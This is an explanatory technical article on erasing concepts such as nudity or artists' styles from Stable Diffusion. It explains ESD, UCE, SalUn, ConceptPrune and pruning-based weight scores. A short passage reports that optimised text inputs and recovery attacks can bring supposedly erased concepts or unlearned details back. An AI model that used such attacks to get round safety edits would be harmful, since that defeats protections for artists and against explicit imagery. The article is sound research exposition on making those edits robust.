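# Erasing concepts from image generators by finding and ablating the weights most sensitive to them

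## Removing a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but still produces everything else. The concept can be an artist's style, a kind of object, or a broad category such as nudity. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from 2022 whose weights anyone can download. One group of methods searches the model for the weights that respond most strongly to the concept and zeroes or retrains only those. If the search works, the edit is small and the concept should be permanently gone. Judging whether it is gone requires some knowledge of how the model generates images.

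### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training a strong one could take hundreds of GPU-days. In a latent diffusion model, an encoder network first compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into an image. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, each side of the latent is an eighth as long as the image's, with four numbers at each position. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, and its latent has 16,384.

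All the drawing happens in that smaller space. During training, the program takes the latent of a real image, adds random noise ε to it, and asks a network to guess the noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the caption $c$ and a number $t$ that marks how much noise there is. The training loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

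To generate a picture, the program runs this in reverse. A text encoder, which stays frozen during training, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The program then draws a latent of pure noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the latent, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. The program often runs 50 of these steps, and then the decoder turns the clean latent into an image.

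At every step the network in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term is the model's estimate of what the prompt contributes to the image, and a scale α above 1 (commonly 7.5) makes the image follow the prompt more closely. One of the main erasure methods is based on the same term with its sign reversed.

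The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net with about 860 million weights. It shrinks the grid in its first half and enlarges it again in its second. It consists mostly of convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours, with transformer blocks placed among them. In each block, self-attention lets image positions exchange information, cross-attention brings in the text, and a feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

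Cross-attention works by matching. One weight matrix turns the features at each image position into a query. Two others, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn each token's vector into a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys and passes on a weighted mix of the values:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. With the prompt "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", positions where fur is forming might match "cat" strongly and so receive more of that token's value, while the painter's name might act across the whole canvas. The table of match strengths is the attention map.

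The feed-forward layer receives the features $z$ at one position, including whatever cross-attention has added, but has no direct access to the prompt. It computes $h = \sigma(W_1 z)$ and then $W_2 h$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025), one of the methods that look for a concept's weights, counts 16 of these layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

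A weight is one number in such a matrix, linking one input unit to one output unit. A neuron is one unit of a layer, such as a single entry of $h$, and its activation depends on many weights. A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights but only two output neurons. Zeroing a weight cuts one connection, whereas silencing a neuron cuts all its outgoing connections. Researchers use these terms loosely. Chavhan and colleagues, for example, call a single weight a "skilled neuron".

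### Why developers edit a finished model

Stable Diffusion was trained on over two billion captioned images from the open web, so it can imitate living artists and produce explicit pictures. The first release included a filter that blanked out images it classified as unsafe, but anyone running the public code could switch it off. Users can also disable steering that guides the model away from a concept during generation, because it happens in the sampling code and doesn't change the weights.

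Another option is to clean the data and train again, as the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. They trained the model from scratch on a web dataset after using a classifier to filter out explicit material. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, this took 200,000 hours on A100 processors, or about a month on the 256 processors used. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, generated one image for each of 4,703 test prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Retraining cut the number only by roughly half, and even that drop is hard to attribute to the filtering alone, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder.

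Filtering can also cause problems that are hard to foresee. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier cases in which removing one kind of unwanted content exposed another, or removing toxic content introduced new biases. If someone complains after release, such as an artist who finds the model copying her, filtering would mean paying for the whole training run again. Editing the finished weights takes minutes or hours and needs little or no new data. Developers of open models also care about editing because it changes the file that people download.

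### Unlearning data and erasing a concept

Research in this area often mixes up two goals. One is machine unlearning, which grew out of data-protection rules such as the right to be forgotten and aims to make a model forget particular training examples. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual standard for success, a new model trained on everything except those examples. A method that needs less computation is judged by how closely its results match that model's. On small problems, researchers can train the new model and see what it does. Fan and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, with the airplanes removed. When asked for an airplane, the model drew unrelated things, while its cars and horses were still good.

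After concept erasure, the edited model should be unable to produce the concept, and its other outputs should be unchanged. There is no model retrained without the concept to compare it with, because nobody knows which of two billion images taught Stable Diffusion what nudity looks like, and retraining it once for every painter would be impractical.

A model can meet one of these goals without the other. Even if it never saw a Van Gogh, it might still assemble a passable one from other pictures with thick paint and swirling skies, so erasure can fail even when unlearning is perfect. In the opposite case, which matters more here, the model may draw no Van Gogh when the prompt names him, although its weights still contain everything needed to paint one.

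What counts as erasure therefore varies between papers. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting as the "disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", which requires only breaking the link between a concept's name and its pictures. In the same month, Gandikota and colleagues made the much stronger claim that their method removes a concept permanently and that even users with access to the weights could not get around the removal.

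### The methods that serve as comparisons

Three methods from 2023 turn up again and again as baselines.

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues just mentioned. It fine-tunes the model against a frozen copy of itself, $\theta^*$, so that the concept's name $c$ produces guidance in the wrong direction. Let $g$ stand for the bracket in the guidance formula above, as the frozen copy computes it for that name. Training pulls the edited model's prediction towards a new target:

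$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta g$$

The factor η sets the strength of the erasure. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights and suits styles that people ask for by name. ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net and suits nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, involves no training. It replaces the key and value matrices of cross-attention with new ones that send the erased concept's text vector $c_i$ to the output of a harmless substitute (an artist's name to "art", for example) and leave the outputs for a list of protected concepts $c_j$ where they were:

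$$\min_W \sum_{i} \lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j} \lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

where $v_i^*$ is the substitute's output. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit takes under a minute.

Forget-Me-Not uses a few reference images to fine-tune the U-Net, reducing the values in the attention maps of the concept's tokens. The loss is the sum of the squared entries in those maps, and as it falls, the image positions stop attending to those tokens. As few as 35 training steps can be enough, which takes about 30 seconds.

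Recent comparisons still include these methods. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD and UCE, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline on more recent generators because UCE needs no retraining and does not depend on one architecture.

### Letting the concept choose the weights

ESD and UCE edit weights chosen by layer type. ESD-x, for example, fine-tunes the cross-attention weights whether the target is Van Gogh or Thomas Kinkade. The alternative is to choose the weights separately for each concept, by finding those most sensitive to it.

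Such a method first scores each weight or neuron by how strongly it responds to the concept. It then selects the highest scorers and records them in a mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weights. Finally, it changes only the selected weights, either by setting them to zero (ablation) or by retraining them (updating). SalUn scores weights by gradient and updates the ones it selects. ConceptPrune compares prompts with and without the concept and ablates about 0.12% of the weights, or around a million.

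A small edit should do little damage to the rest of the model, and if it removes the weights that produce the concept, rewording the prompt should not bring the concept back. This assumes that only a few weights encode the concept. It also assumes that the sensitivity score identifies those weights and few others, but a weight that responds to "Van Gogh" may respond to every oil painting. Finally, it assumes that ablating the weights destroys the knowledge, when it might only block the usual route to it. Any of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true, and the edited model could still appear to have lost the concept when tested with an ordinary prompt.

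### How researchers measure erasure

The simplest test uses objects. Gandikota and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. They erased each class in turn with ESD-u, generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and labelled them with an image classifier. Erased-class accuracy is the share of images generated for the erased class that the classifier still recognises as that class. Preserved-class accuracy is the same measure for the other nine classes. Successful erasure should lower erased-class accuracy without lowering preserved-class accuracy.

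| Erased class | Erased-class accuracy, before and after (%) | Preserved-class accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 → 0.4 | 75.8 → 49.4 |
| Parachute | 98.0 → 23.8 | 76.0 → 65.4 |
| Church | 73.8 → 54.2 | 78.7 → 71.6 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 → 0.6 | 85.1 → 64.5 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 → 12.6 | 78.2 → 63.2 |

The edit removed the French horn almost completely, but the score on everything else fell by 26 points. With churches, it tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. The unedited model could barely draw a cassette player that the classifier recognised, so a score near zero after the edit is little evidence that the edit worked.

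The standard test set for nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the source of the 4,703 prompts above. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* from prompts that real users had written. It covers seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic wording, so a list of banned words would catch almost none of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced inappropriate images 34% to 52% of the time, depending on the category.

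Erasure papers usually measure nudity by running a detector called NudeNet on the generated images and counting the detections. ESD-u reduced the count from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Raising the strength η from 1 to 10 increased the drop to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. Counts from different papers are not safe to compare, because Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while the ESD count covers several kinds of exposed body part.

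Two further measures check whether the model still works in general. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image classifier turns every picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the generated pictures with those of real ones, $m_w$ and $C_w$:

$$\lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

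On 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, unedited Stable Diffusion had an FID of 14.50 and ESD-u had an FID of 13.68, where lower is better. The edited model perhaps scored better because the reference photographs contain no nudity either. FID compares one large set of images with another, so the loss of a single neighbouring style could easily leave the score almost unchanged.

CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches a text, using a separate model trained on images and their captions. With ordinary prompts, a high score means the generator still follows instructions. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists at once, the score fell from 31.32 to 30.08. At 500 artists it was 21.06, and FID had risen from about 15 to 72, so the generator had broken somewhere between those two points. Researchers also compare images with the name of the erased concept, in which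 case a low score is better.

All of these tests use plain prompts. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an altered input makes an edited model produce the erased concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, illustrates the gap between plain prompts and altered inputs, although it reports classifier accuracy instead. After a UCE edit, the classifier found the erased concept in 4.4% of images when the prompt named it, and in 71.2% when an optimised text vector replaced the name. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish models that avoid a concept from models that have lost it. A low attack success rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because it covers only the inputs that the testers tried.

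## Scores that tie a weight to a concept

Most erasure scores come from network pruning, which shrinks a trained network by setting some of its weights to zero. Both pruning and erasure score every weight, but pruning looks for weights the network doesn't need, while erasure looks for weights the concept depends on. The usual ways of computing these scores often give different results.

### Scores borrowed from pruning

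The score that takes the least computation is the weight's magnitude, $|w|$. It uses no data, so it ranks the weights the same way for Van Gogh as for cassette players. It is also only a rough guide to a weight's general importance. According to *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, pruning by magnitude often removes the wrong weights, because a network may need some small ones to keep its error low.

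In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed scoring a weight by how much the training error $E$ would change if someone deleted it. Measuring that directly means running the data through the network again for every weight, so they estimated it with a Taylor series. If $\delta u_i$ is the change made to weight $u_i$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the error with respect to that weight, and $h_{ij}$ are the second derivatives, then

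$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j$$

Le Cun and colleagues kept only the middle sum. The gradient sum vanishes if training has reached a minimum, where the error is flat in every direction. The last sum describes how deleting one weight alters the effect of deleting another, and they dropped it because even their network of about 2,600 weights had 6.5 million second derivatives. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k = -u_k$, which leaves the score

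$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}u_k^2}{2}$$

On a network that recognized handwritten zip codes, the summed scores predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or about 30% of the weights. After that the predictions became less accurate, partly because the sum left out interactions between weights.

A fully trained model has a gradient near zero when averaged over all its training data, but the gradient may not be near zero over the images of one concept, or for a loss designed to make the model forget. This makes it useful for erasure. The simplest gradient score is the absolute slope, $|\partial L/\partial w|$, where $L$ is the loss the method uses. Fan and colleagues base SalUn on this score, by analogy with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's output.

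Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put a switch $c_j$ on every weight, so that the network computes with $c_jw_j$ in place of $w_j$. Turning the switch from 1 to 0 removes the connection. Trying every switch in turn would again be far too slow, so they treated the switch as a dial and took the derivative of the loss at $c_j = 1$. By the chain rule this is the weight times its gradient:

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right| = \left|w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|$$

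Lee and colleagues divide each value by the sum over all weights, which preserves the ranking, and call the result connection sensitivity. Multiplying by $w_j$ changes the ranking because the plain gradient measures the effect of adding a small amount to the weight, whereas connection sensitivity measures the effect of shrinking it by a small percentage. A tiny weight with a steep gradient therefore scores high on the plain gradient and low on connection sensitivity. One backward pass gives the scores for all the weights.

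Wanda, a method for pruning language models, needs no gradients at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from a unit with two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Magnitude pruning always cuts the smaller weight, but if its input is a hundred times larger, cutting it does more damage to $y$. They therefore multiply each weight by the norm of its input over a set of sample texts:

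$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values. Removing $W_{ij}$ changes the output by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each example, and the squares of those changes add up to $S_{ij}^2$, so the score exactly measures the effect of removing a single weight on a single linear output. Sun and colleagues describe it as something like Optimal Brain Damage applied to each output unit separately, to preserve that unit's own output. The score doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the changed output.

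The score worked well for compression. When Sun and colleagues used it to remove half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, a language model, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, while magnitude pruning lowered it to 46.9%. They compared weights only within each row of the matrix, which holds the connections into one output unit, and this worked better than comparing across a whole layer. It brought no such benefit in image classifiers. Later pruning methods, including *Wanda++* (2025), add gradient information back to the score.

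### Neurons that respond to a task

A different line of work scored neurons by their activations. With two sets of inputs, one with some property and one without it, the simplest such score for neuron $k$ is the difference between its average activations $\bar{a}_k$:

$$r_k = \left|\bar{a}_k^{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_k^{\text{without}}\right|$$

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used this to rank neurons by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender. In an image generator, the two sets would be target and reference prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat".

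In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) treated every neuron in a language model as a classifier. For each of 1,641 concepts, they collected sentences with and without the concept and measured how well each neuron's activation alone separated the two groups. For half of the concepts that were ordinary word senses, at most seven of the 221,184 neurons in RoBERTa-L reached an average precision of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The researchers called such neurons expert units.

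Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons that predict the answer to a task, such as whether a film review is positive. They trained 127 artificial prompt tokens for the task and recorded each feed-forward neuron's average activation on each token. A neuron counted as predictive if activations above that average went with positive reviews, or with negative ones. The best single neuron classified film reviews with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its trained prompt.

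Chavhan and colleagues cite both studies as reasons to look for concepts in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion. Their term "skilled neuron" echoes Wang and colleagues' "skill neuron", but in ConceptPrune it means a single weight. ConceptPrune scores each weight with Wanda's formula.

### A worked example

Suppose an output unit has three incoming connections, A, B and C, with weights 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5. The average gradients of some concept loss are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.8. The input norms are 1, 6 and 2 on the target prompts, and 1, 1 and 2.5 on an equally large set of reference prompts.

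| Score | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | A |
| Absolute gradient | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | C |
| Weight times gradient | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.40 | C |
| Wanda, target prompts | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.00 | B |
| Wanda, reference prompts | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.25 | C |

Each connection ranks first on at least one score. The rankings differ most for B, which has the highest Wanda score on the target prompts and the lowest score for weight times gradient. A lot of signal flows through B when the prompt names Van Gogh, but turning B down slightly barely changes the loss. Later layers may not use that signal, or another part of the network may also supply it, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

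C scores 1.00 on the target prompts, which name Van Gogh, and 1.25 on the reference prompts, which don't, so it helps draw cats in general. A scores the same on both sets, and only B scores higher on the target prompts. ConceptPrune makes this kind of comparison before it zeroes any weights. The table omits the difference in average activation because it has a single value for the whole output unit and can't distinguish between the unit's three connections.

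### Cutting from the other end

Lee and colleagues keep the highest-scoring weights and discard the rest, while Sun and colleagues zero the lowest-scoring weights in each row. Both aim to preserve the network's behavior. Erasure instead computes the scores on the concept and then zeroes or retrains the highest-scoring weights.

Success in compression is weak evidence about the highest-scoring weights. If a model still works after losing the lowest-scoring half of its weights, the score identified weights that the model can spare. The highest-scoring weights may still be dispensable, or may serve more than one function. Some scores also rely on approximations that are better suited to low-scoring weights. Le Cun and colleagues noted that the terms they had dropped from the Taylor series matter more as larger weights are removed.

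Scoring errors also have different consequences in compression and erasure. If a weight's score is too high, compression keeps a useless weight and wastes a little memory, while erasure damages a weight that some other concept may depend on. If the score is too low, compression removes something the model needed, while erasure leaves part of the concept in place.

### Four things "tied to a concept" can mean

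Papers often describe high-scoring weights as responsible for a concept. That can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The weight's signal, or its effect on the loss, changes with the concept | Compare inputs with and without the concept |
| Need | The model can't produce the concept without the weight | Zero the weight and ask for the concept |
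| Sufficiency | The weight's signal is enough to bring the concept about | Supply the signal when the prompt doesn't ask for the concept |
| Exclusivity | The weight serves nothing else | Zero the weight and ask for everything else |

To erase a concept completely, the selected weights must be necessary, as a group, for generating it. A clean edit also requires that they be used only for that concept. A high score is evidence only that a weight responds to the concept. For example, two redundant weights can both score high even though the model can still generate the concept when either one is removed.

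Suppose that two weights, 1.0 and 0.9, feed the same unit, and that each receives an input of 1 on a Van Gogh prompt. The picture gets a swirling sky if the sum of their contributions reaches some threshold. Either weight is enough alone if the threshold is 0.8, but both are needed if it is 1.5. The Wanda scores are 1.0 and 0.9 in both cases, because the threshold lies further along in the network. A method that selects only weights scoring above 0.95 would zero the 1.0 weight. This would remove the sky if the threshold were 1.5 but leave it unchanged if the threshold were 0.8.

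Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates. Activation patching means running a network on one prompt while overwriting some activations with values saved from another. Putting values from a prompt without the behaviour into a run that shows it tests whether those activations are necessary, while the reverse tests whether they are sufficient, and neither result implies the other. Redundancy also occurs in real language models, where some attention heads do little until a researcher disables the heads that normally do the job. In one case they cite, these backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect.

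Antverg and Belinkov found that neurons carrying gender information in a multilingual language model could change its output even though they were hardly needed for it. They took the 50 neurons in an early layer whose activations differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words. Shifting those activations towards the other gender made the model predict a wrong word 49% of the time, and most of these errors were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced errors only 1% of the time.

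Other experiments have shown that models need some high-scoring neurons. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of their skill neurons, accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed randomly chosen neurons. This result depended on the score they used. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had reported that neurons selective for one class were no more important to a network than unselective ones. When Wang and colleagues tried that paper's selectivity index on their own models, the neurons it ranked highest mattered no more than random ones, even though both scores measure response. Redundancy may explain part of the conflict in this literature. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing units one at a time can mislead when other units do the same work, and an experiment that removed them cumulatively suggested that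 selective units do help.

Suau and colleagues tested whether expert units are sufficient to produce a concept by forcing them on. When they held 50 football units active in GPT2-L, about 0.012% of the units they examined, the model continued an abstract about transformers as if it were about players and coaches. With 200 "bird" units active, the text degenerated into repetitions of "bird". This is good evidence that a few units can trigger a concept, but it doesn't show whether the model could still write about birds with those units silenced, which is what matters for erasure.

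Exclusivity is harder to establish because no test can cover every other concept. Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for different concepts. For "chair" and "table" in the sense of furniture, 46% of the units on either list were on both, so silencing the chair units would also silence many table units. Comparing a concept with a reference set can reveal overlap only with the concepts in that set. For example, the input to a weight that carries thick brushstrokes might have a norm of 6 for Van Gogh, 6 for Monet and 1 for a plain cat. Comparing Van Gogh only with plain cats would make that weight look specific to him.

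A weight that suppresses the concept can also score high. If the swirling-sky unit had a third weight of −1.0, again with an input of 1, its Wanda score would equal that of the stronger of the first two weights. But this weight subtracts from the total, so zeroing it would make the sky more likely. Connection sensitivity also ignores the sign. Lee and colleagues designed it that way to keep any connection with a large influence on the loss, whether the connection raised or lowered it.

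### Slopes and removals

Another weakness of gradient scores is that they describe the effect of a very small change in a weight, even though ablation sets the weight to zero. This is because a gradient is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. Lee and colleagues state that their derivative is an infinitesimal version of the change they care about.

Connection C from the worked example has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.8. If the slope stayed constant as the weight fell to zero, removing C would raise the loss by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Now suppose the loss curves downwards, with a second derivative of −3.2. The curvature term in the Taylor series is then ½ × (−3.2) × 0.5² = −0.4, which cancels the predicted rise. Removing C would therefore leave the loss unchanged, even though C has the highest gradient score of the three connections.

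Gradient scores can also be zero for a weight that matters. The loss $(w-1)^2$ has zero slope at $w = 1$, so both gradient scores are zero, but removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 1. Optimal Brain Damage gets this case right because it uses the second derivative, which is 2, and so gives a score of 1. In the AND gate, the total of 1.9 is far enough above the threshold of 1.5 that small changes to either weight do nothing. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though removing either weight would lose the sky.

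Averaging the gradient over images can also miss a sensitive weight. If the gradient is +2 on half the concept's images and −2 on the other half, the average is zero, even though the weight affects every image.

How much this matters depends on whether the method then retrains the weights or ablates them. Retraining changes weights in small steps, and the plain gradient shows which weights the first step would change most, so it suits SalUn, which retrains. For ablation, which sets weights to zero, the gradient is a weaker guide. Multiplying it by the weight accounts for the distance to zero but not for changes in the slope along the way. Some methods avoid relying on one slope by training the switches themselves with an erasing loss.

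A score that rates weights one at a time cannot account for their interactions. In the OR gate, removing either weight alone has no effect, so their individual effects sum to zero, but removing both makes the sky disappear. Le Cun and colleagues left this kind of interaction out of their formula. Such interactions matter for ConceptPrune because many of the weights it zeroes feed the same units.

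### Checking a score against a known location

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one score against another is circular, because it measures whether two methods agree, and both may be wrong. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the success of an edit did not depend on targeting the weights that a localisation method had picked.

They solved this by deciding in advance where a language model would store something. They took 1,200 fictional people, with personal details, from the existing PANORAMA dataset, divided them into six groups, and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text still updated the whole model. The resulting models, with one billion and seven billion weights, could answer questions about many of these people,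 and the researchers knew which weights had learned the answers.

Boglioni and colleagues then used current unlearning methods to remove the details of people from three of the groups. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks designed to bring the details back often worked. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the correct weights, it removed the details more thoroughly and resisted the same attacks better.

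The experiment used language models whose facts had been deliberately confined to scattered weights, and Stable Diffusion may store a painter's style differently. Still, its results separate failure to find the right weights from failure to change them effectively. Even a simple method worked well when it changed the right weights, and the existing methods were mostly changing the wrong ones. Researchers can't do the same check on the weights that SalUn or ConceptPrune selects, because nobody chose in advance where Stable Diffusion would store Van Gogh's style.

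## How SalUn picks weights by gradient and retrains them

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, dates from October 2023. Fan and colleagues designed it for both image classifiers and image generators. It scores every weight once by gradient, then fine-tunes the higher-scoring half until the model generates something else when given the concept's name.

### From gradient to mask

SalUn starts from a set of examples to forget, $\mathcal{D}_f$. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Fan and colleagues used the model to generate 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person". They then computed the ordinary training loss on those images, and they called it the forgetting loss, $\ell_f$. This loss is the squared error of the noise prediction for a generator, or the classification loss for a classifier.

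The score is the absolute gradient of that loss at the original weights $\theta_o$, before any training. The mask $m$ has a 1 wherever the score reaches a threshold $\gamma$ and a 0 everywhere else:

$$m = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\lvert \nabla_\theta \ell_f(\theta_o)\rvert \ge \gamma\,\right]$$

Fan and colleagues call the marked weights salient. Suppose a network has six weights with gradients 0.02, −0.9, 0.3, −0.05, 0.6 and −0.1. The median of their absolute values is 0.2, halfway between 0.1 and 0.3. Setting the threshold at the median gives the mask 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.

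SalUn uses the median as its default threshold, so about half of all weights count as salient for any concept. Half of Stable Diffusion's U-Net is about 430 million weights, whereas ConceptPrune zeroes around a million. SalUn's success therefore can't show that a concept is stored in few weights.

Training then looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that applies only where the mask is 1:

$$\theta_u = m \odot (\theta_o + \Delta\theta) + (1 - m)\odot\theta_o$$

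The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Weights outside the mask keep their original values. Weights inside it start from their original values and change in small steps, and SalUn does not set them to zero. SalUn therefore updates selected weights rather than ablating them in the strict sense, so much of what a salient weight contributed to the concept may remain after the edit.

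### Retraining the selected half

For classifiers, SalUn builds on an older method called random labelling. It gives every image in the forgetting set a wrong label and fine-tunes the model on those labels, along with correctly labelled images from the rest of the data. The version for generators replaces the wrong label with a wrong prompt:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t, c)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\ell_{\text{MSE}}(\theta_u; \mathcal{D}_r)$$

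Here $x_t$ is a noisy image of the concept, $c$ is the prompt for that concept and $c'$ is a prompt for something else. In the nudity experiment, $c'$ was "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The expectation is a matching term, which falls as the model's noise predictions for the two prompts become more alike. The rest of the formula is a preservation term, the ordinary training loss on a set of images to keep, $\mathcal{D}_r$, weighted by β. Fan and colleagues set β to 0.5 and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data.

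A useless model that ignored prompts altogether would satisfy the matching term, because its predictions for $c$ and $c'$ would always agree. The preservation term works against this, but only for the kinds of images it is computed on. For nudity, these were 800 generated pictures of clothed people, so nothing in the loss directly protected landscapes, animals or painting styles.

Neither loss term requires the model to lose the ability to draw the concept. The model can reach a low loss by learning to treat one phrase as another, while keeping everything it needs to draw a nude person. SalUn also computes the mask from a different loss than the one it trains on, so a weight can have a steep gradient for the ordinary loss on nude images and still change very little during training on the matching term.

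### How close SalUn comes to a retrained classifier

Fan and colleagues ran their most detailed comparison on ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They picked 10% or 50% of the training images at random, applied each unlearning method to forget them, and compared the result with a model trained from scratch on the remaining images. The four measures were accuracy on the forgotten images, on the remaining images and on new test images, and the result of a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to predict whether an image was in its training data. They averaged the absolute differences from the retrained model across the four measures. For SalUn at 10%, the differences were 2.39, 0.38, 0.33 and 1.51 points, an average of 1.15.

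| Method | What it does | Gap, 10% forgotten | Gap, 50% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Random labelling on salient weights | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| ℓ1-sparse | Fine-tunes on the remaining data while pushing weights towards zero | 2.26 | 5.72 |
| Boundary shrink | Moves forgotten images across the decision boundary | 2.67 | 8.13 |
| Boundary expanding | Adds a temporary extra class for forgotten images | 2.76 | 3.72 |
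| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the remaining data | 3.78 | 6.79 |
| Influence unlearning | Estimates how the weights would differ without the data | 4.06 | 5.36 |
| Gradient ascent | Reverses training on the forgotten images | 4.12 | 7.15 |
| Random labelling | Trains on wrong labels, with no mask | 7.15 | 6.65 |

SalUn had the smallest gap from the retrained model in both cases. With 10% of the data to forget, it took under three minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. With half the data to forget, its accuracy on the forgotten images was within 0.2 points of the retrained model's. Most of the remaining gap came from lower accuracy on the retained images, which was 94.28%, compared with 100% for the retrained model.

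The images in a random tenth of CIFAR-10 share no concept, so these results are weak evidence about concept erasure. Fan and colleagues also made the classifier forget a whole class, which is closer to erasing a concept. In that test, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse both had an average gap of 0.56, while random labelling without a mask had an average gap of 3.20.

### Results on image generators

Fan and colleagues made the same comparison for generated images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which was small enough to retrain without airplanes. Retraining took 80,000 iterations and SalUn took 1,000. SalUn, ESD and the retrained model all reached 100% unlearning accuracy, meaning that the classifier recognised no airplanes in the images generated for that class. SalUn's FID was 11.21, close to the retrained model's 11.69, and ESD's was 17.37.

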